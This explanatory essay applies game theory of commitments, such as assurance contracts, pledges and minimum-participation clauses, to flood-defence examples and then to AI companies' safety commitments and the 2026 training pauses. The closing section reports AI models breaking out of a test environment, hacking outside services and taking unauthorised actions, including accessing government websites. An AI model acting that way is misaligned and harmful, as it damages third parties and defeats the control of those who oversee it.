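An unconditional promise can secure cooperation in a stag hunt. If one of the two towns pays first, openly and irrevocably, its neighbour must choose between paying 1 to complete the repair and paying 5 for a wall. The first town only has to trust its neighbour to understand this choice.

Committing first can reduce total contributions when one agent's effort replaces another's. If six of ten towns must pay, each town would prefer that six others do. The first four to speak can secure this by committing to pay nothing, because the last six will then have to pay. Varian (1994) found in *Sequential contributions to public goods* that people who contribute in turn provide no more in total than people who contribute at the same time, and often less. If they bid for the right to go first, the person who values the good least wins. The town least worried about catastrophe would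 therefore speak first and leave its more worried neighbours to pay.

*Sequential vs. simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that partly confirms Varian's prediction. Pairs of players provided less when they took turns than when they contributed simultaneously. But some second movers punished free-riding leaders by contributing less than their own interests required. A leader who expects a frightened follower to make up the difference may therefore be wrong, because the follower may choose to risk the flood rather than be exploited.

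Two towns that both try to commit first can cause the disaster themselves. Suppose one payment of 1 by either town is enough to save both. If they talk, they will draw lots, at an average cost of 0.5 each. A town that binds itself to pay nothing saves that 0.5 if its neighbour has stayed flexible, but loses $L$ if the neighbour has bound itself too. It should take the risk only if the chance that its neighbour is doing the same is below

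$$\frac{1}{2L - 1}.$$

This is about 0.5% at $L = 100$ and 0.05% at $L = 1{,}000$. A catastrophe-averse town should almost never try this. If a bolder neighbour knows that, it can safely commit first.

Setting a good example helps a little when the task is to restrain a harm. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) found that followers invested about 13% less in a harmful activity when a leader did this. A leader should hope for a larger effect only if its restraint makes restraint more worthwhile for others, as a payment does in the stag hunt.

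### Promising on condition that others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if enough others act too. In an assurance contract, people pledge money towards a target and get it back if the pledges fall short. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) showed that with refunds, and under fairly strict assumptions about how players reason, private contributions lead to an efficient result. The contract removes the fear of wasted effort that Tabarrok describes, since nobody pays towards a dike that too few others will help to build.

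A frightened town fears the flood much more than a wasted payment, so learning in time that the pledges have failed matters more to it than avoiding the waste. Suppose two towns can each pledge 1, which they owe only if both pledge. If a town learns of a failure in time to build its own wall, it pays 1 when its neighbour pledges and 5 for the wall when its neighbour doesn't, so pledging is never worse than building at once. The trust it needs in its neighbour falls from 0.96 to zero, and it is zero for any value of $L$.

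If the town learns too late to build, it gets its 1 back but still loses 100. Pledging then makes sense only when

$$p\,c + (1-p)L \leq d, \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \frac{L-d}{L-c},$$

which is again about 0.96. In between, the town may have time to build but have to pay more for a hurried wall:

| What the town can do if the pledges fail | Trust needed at $L = 100$ | Trust needed at $L = 1{,}000$ |
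|---|---|---|
| Build the wall for 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a hurried wall for 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Get a refund only | 0.96 | 0.996 |

An early deadline therefore does more than a refund to help frightened towns cooperate, because $L$ no longer affects how much trust they need. But collecting the pledges must not take too long. If the dam has a 1% chance of bursting in the meantime, a town with $L = 100$ needs about 25% trust to wait for the result instead of building at once, and a town with $L = 1{,}000$ should not wait at all.

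Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, adds a bonus that an entrepreneur pays to everyone who pledged if the contract fails. If it succeeds, the entrepreneur takes a profit. If nobody sells walls, a refund already makes a pledge safe, and even a tiny bonus gives a town that expects failure a reason to sign. If signing means giving up the chance to build a wall, the bonus would have to be 95 to remove the need for trust at $L = 100$. The entrepreneur would in effect be selling flood insurance and would need enough money to pay every town that had signed.

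### When fewer than all must pledge

Free-riding returns as soon as the contract can succeed without everyone. Suppose six of ten towns must pledge, nobody sells walls, $L = 100$ and a failed repair makes a flood certain. Without refunds, a town should pay if it expects each of the others to pay with a probability between 0.18 and 0.89. Refunds remove the lower limit because a town no longer loses its money if only three or four towns pay. The upper limit stays at 0.89 because a town that expects six others to pledge still does better by keeping its money.

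Requiring all ten towns to pledge removes this temptation. No town can get a repaired dam without paying, and none loses money if another refuses. But if each town independently has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, the contract succeeds only about 60% of the time. The towns might therefore agree to accept six pledges if they cannot get ten. A town that foresees this has reason to refuse at first, in the hope of being one of the four that pay nothing. Building separate walls is a better fallback, because a town that refuses to pledge then has to pay for its own wall.

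Treaties often contain a similar rule, called a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has to act until enough countries have joined. In the earlier coalition model at $L = 60$, the stable coalition had only two members. A clause requiring all ten towns would make each of them pivotal, and each would gain 5 by joining. But the clause works only if the towns would keep to it after a refusal. If one town stayed out, the other nine would still gain 4.4 each by dropping the clause and paying anyway, and the town that refused would gain 5.4.

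A minimum-participation clause can also give great bargaining power to the last party needed to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after ratification by industrial countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

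A promise to match payments avoids a fixed threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma with $L = 75$, paying 1 gives a town protection worth 0.75 to it. If its neighbour has promised to match every payment, paying 1 gives the town protection worth 1.5, so it should pay.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) extend this idea to repeated contributions in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*. In their scheme, called linear compensation, a player that falls short owes more in the next period and the others owe less. If player $i$ has a target of $q_i$ and fell short by $s_i$, its next contribution is

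$$q_i + \alpha\,(s_i - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average shortfall and $\alpha$ sets the severity of the penalty.

Suppose ten towns owe one payment each per year, $L = 30$ and $\alpha = 1$. A town that skips a payment saves 1 and loses 0.3 in protection, a net gain of 0.7. The next year it owes 1.9, so it loses 0.9, more than it gained. The other nine owe 0.9 each, which keeps the total at ten. They have no reason to forgive the defaulter, because they profit from the penalty. A threat to abandon the dam for good would be harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out. However, the valley's flood risk is still one percentage point higher in the year of the missed payment, and later payments cannot undo a flood. The scheme also works only if the defaulter agrees to pay its larger bill.

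### Pledges and binding agreements in experiments and models

Unenforced pledges seem to help when they tell people what others intend. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, using a collective-risk game for six players with a 50% risk. In some groups, players could twice announce how much they planned to give, without having to keep to it:

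| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting positions | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal starting positions | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The larger one is more encouraging, because unequal players have more to agree on before they can share the cost.

Pledges were much less reliable in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain threshold, where players often gained by breaking them. The pair's later paper, *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), tested whether public criticism would help. Letting players review each other's pledges led them to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they gave.

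Binding agreements can be hard to form when they don't cover everyone. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players set up a body that would punish members who did not contribute in full. The body worked well when it formed, but players were often unwilling to form one that covered only part of the group, even when its members would have gained, apparently because many people dislike being exploited by those who stay out. A catastrophe-averse agent should therefore not count on partners to accept a partial coalition just because it has enough members.

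*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports laboratory evidence that refund bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by 50% or more. Paying bonuses only to people who pledged early worked as well as paying them to everyone, and cost less. Early pledges are especially useful to a town that needs time to build a wall.

The Anh Han and his co-authors have studied whether the habit of making prior agreements could spread by imitation. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), some players pay to arrange an agreement before a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Cooperation becomes common if arranging the agreement is cheap enough, and it reaches higher levels than when players pay to punish defectors afterwards.

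In the two-town dilemma with $L = 75$, compensation above 0.25 removes the temptation to defect. Fully compensating the town that kept its word takes 0.35, because that town loses 0.25 plus perhaps 0.1 for arranging the agreement. After a flood, the town that broke the agreement may have nothing left to pay with, so compensation works for a catastrophe only if the money has already been set aside somewhere safe.

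In *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games* (2017), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found that a group should require more members to commit before going ahead when free-riding is more tempting and when agreements cost more to arrange. Their *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?* (2015) found that limiting how much non-committers benefit usually works better than abandoning the project, especially in large groups. Towns can't limit who benefits from a dam, because it protects everyone below it.

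Han and colleagues also modelled a race to develop AI in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Companies in the model can choose whether to promise to work safely, and those that break their promise face a penalty. In a short race, this arrangement gave good results under all the conditions the researchers considered. The result depends on the penalty, but AI companies have so far made most of their safety promises without one.

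### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic replaced a promise to act alone if necessary with promises that depend on its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause, even alone, if its safeguards fell behind.

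The promise had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let the company lower its standards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

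Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise. Its main argument is that the risk from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests of its models had given ambiguous results, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections.

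Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think their judgments were unreasonable. But the same problem would affect any promise where the promiser decides whether the trigger has been met, since a heavier penalty also gives the promiser more reason to overlook the trigger.

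Whether a company should pause alone depends on three changes in the chance of catastrophe. Let $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ be the fall that comes from making its own models safer, $\Delta_{\text{example}}$ the further fall if others follow its example, and $\Delta_{\text{lead}}$ the rise if less careful rivals move ahead. If $c$ is the cost of pausing, the company should do so when

$$(\Delta_{\text{own}} + \Delta_{\text{example}} - \Delta_{\text{lead}})\,L > c.$$

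For a company that is extremely averse to catastrophe, lost revenue hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the sum in brackets is positive. Greater aversion cannot settle a disagreement about whether it is. Anthropic argues that the sum could be negative. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt others to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence remains ambiguous.

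He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers joint restraint to a race. An offer to stop if others stop would not attract a company that prefers the race.

### The new conditions

The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

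| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
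| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of the first two promises requires Anthropic to delay anything if one competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards. The second resembles an assurance contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose four competitors are close behind, each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of being able to confirm this for each one that does. The condition would then be met only about 10% of the time. Signatories to an assurance contract are also told when it has taken effect, whereas here Anthropic judges the evidence itself, so its competitors cannot be sure that improving their own safeguards would trigger the promise.

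Williams and Freund observe that the old promise was already conditional in principle, because of the escape clause, but that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because the default is now to go ahead with the weaker safeguards.

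At first they viewed the change rather negatively, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, and because they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. But they warned that Anthropic would still largely be evaluating its own work, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

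In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. He still thinks the change broke a promise that people had relied on, and argues that it made it harder for others to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy, though he accepts that it was responsible for giving a different impression. Both points can be true. A promise is easy to abandon when its maker can rewrite it, so rivals should have given this one little weight, and those who gave it more now have reason to discount the next one.

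Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) described as a change of wording, not substance. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This somewhat reduces the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the same three conditions and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Under its new definition, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, and automation is a plausible cause.

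According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Such an arrangement is closer to a usable assurance contract than the company's own policy, because the participants would share both the trigger for stopping and the evidence that others had stopped.

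### Pausing without a promise

Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work without waiting for such an agreement. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company also added monitoring that raised the computing costs of the monitored work by about 20%.

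Not all of OpenAI's rivals slowed down too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to, and the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta, another large developer, as doing the opposite. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also halted some higher-risk training for several weeks, after incidents with its own models, which it had disclosed in July. A pause that rivals don't know about can neither reassure them nor tempt them to relax.

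OpenAI paused again in September after its AI agents exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), a condition that depended on its own confidence and not on what its competitors did.

OpenAI had left itself room to respond to competitors in other circumstances. AI News quotes a clause from its 2025 safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable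 standards. It called for shared thresholds so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. At least one of Anthropic's main rivals, then, says it would prefer joint restraint to a race.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejects a complete halt to AI development. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Smaller-scale research continued, and according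 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it will recover some of the lost time.

If the leading companies are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close, so the first of its three promises may rarely apply. It delayed this model anyway, and a delay that sets a company back is better evidence of its intentions than a promise it can rewrite. But these pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year while a rival carried on, because they lasted weeks and most followed incidents involving the pausing company's own models, where a pause made those models safer whatever competitors did.

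Amodei argues that only legislation can ensure that every company complies. He proposes several rules, including a waiting period before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, while Anthropic will try 14 days by itself. The difference roughly measures how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its competitors must wait too.
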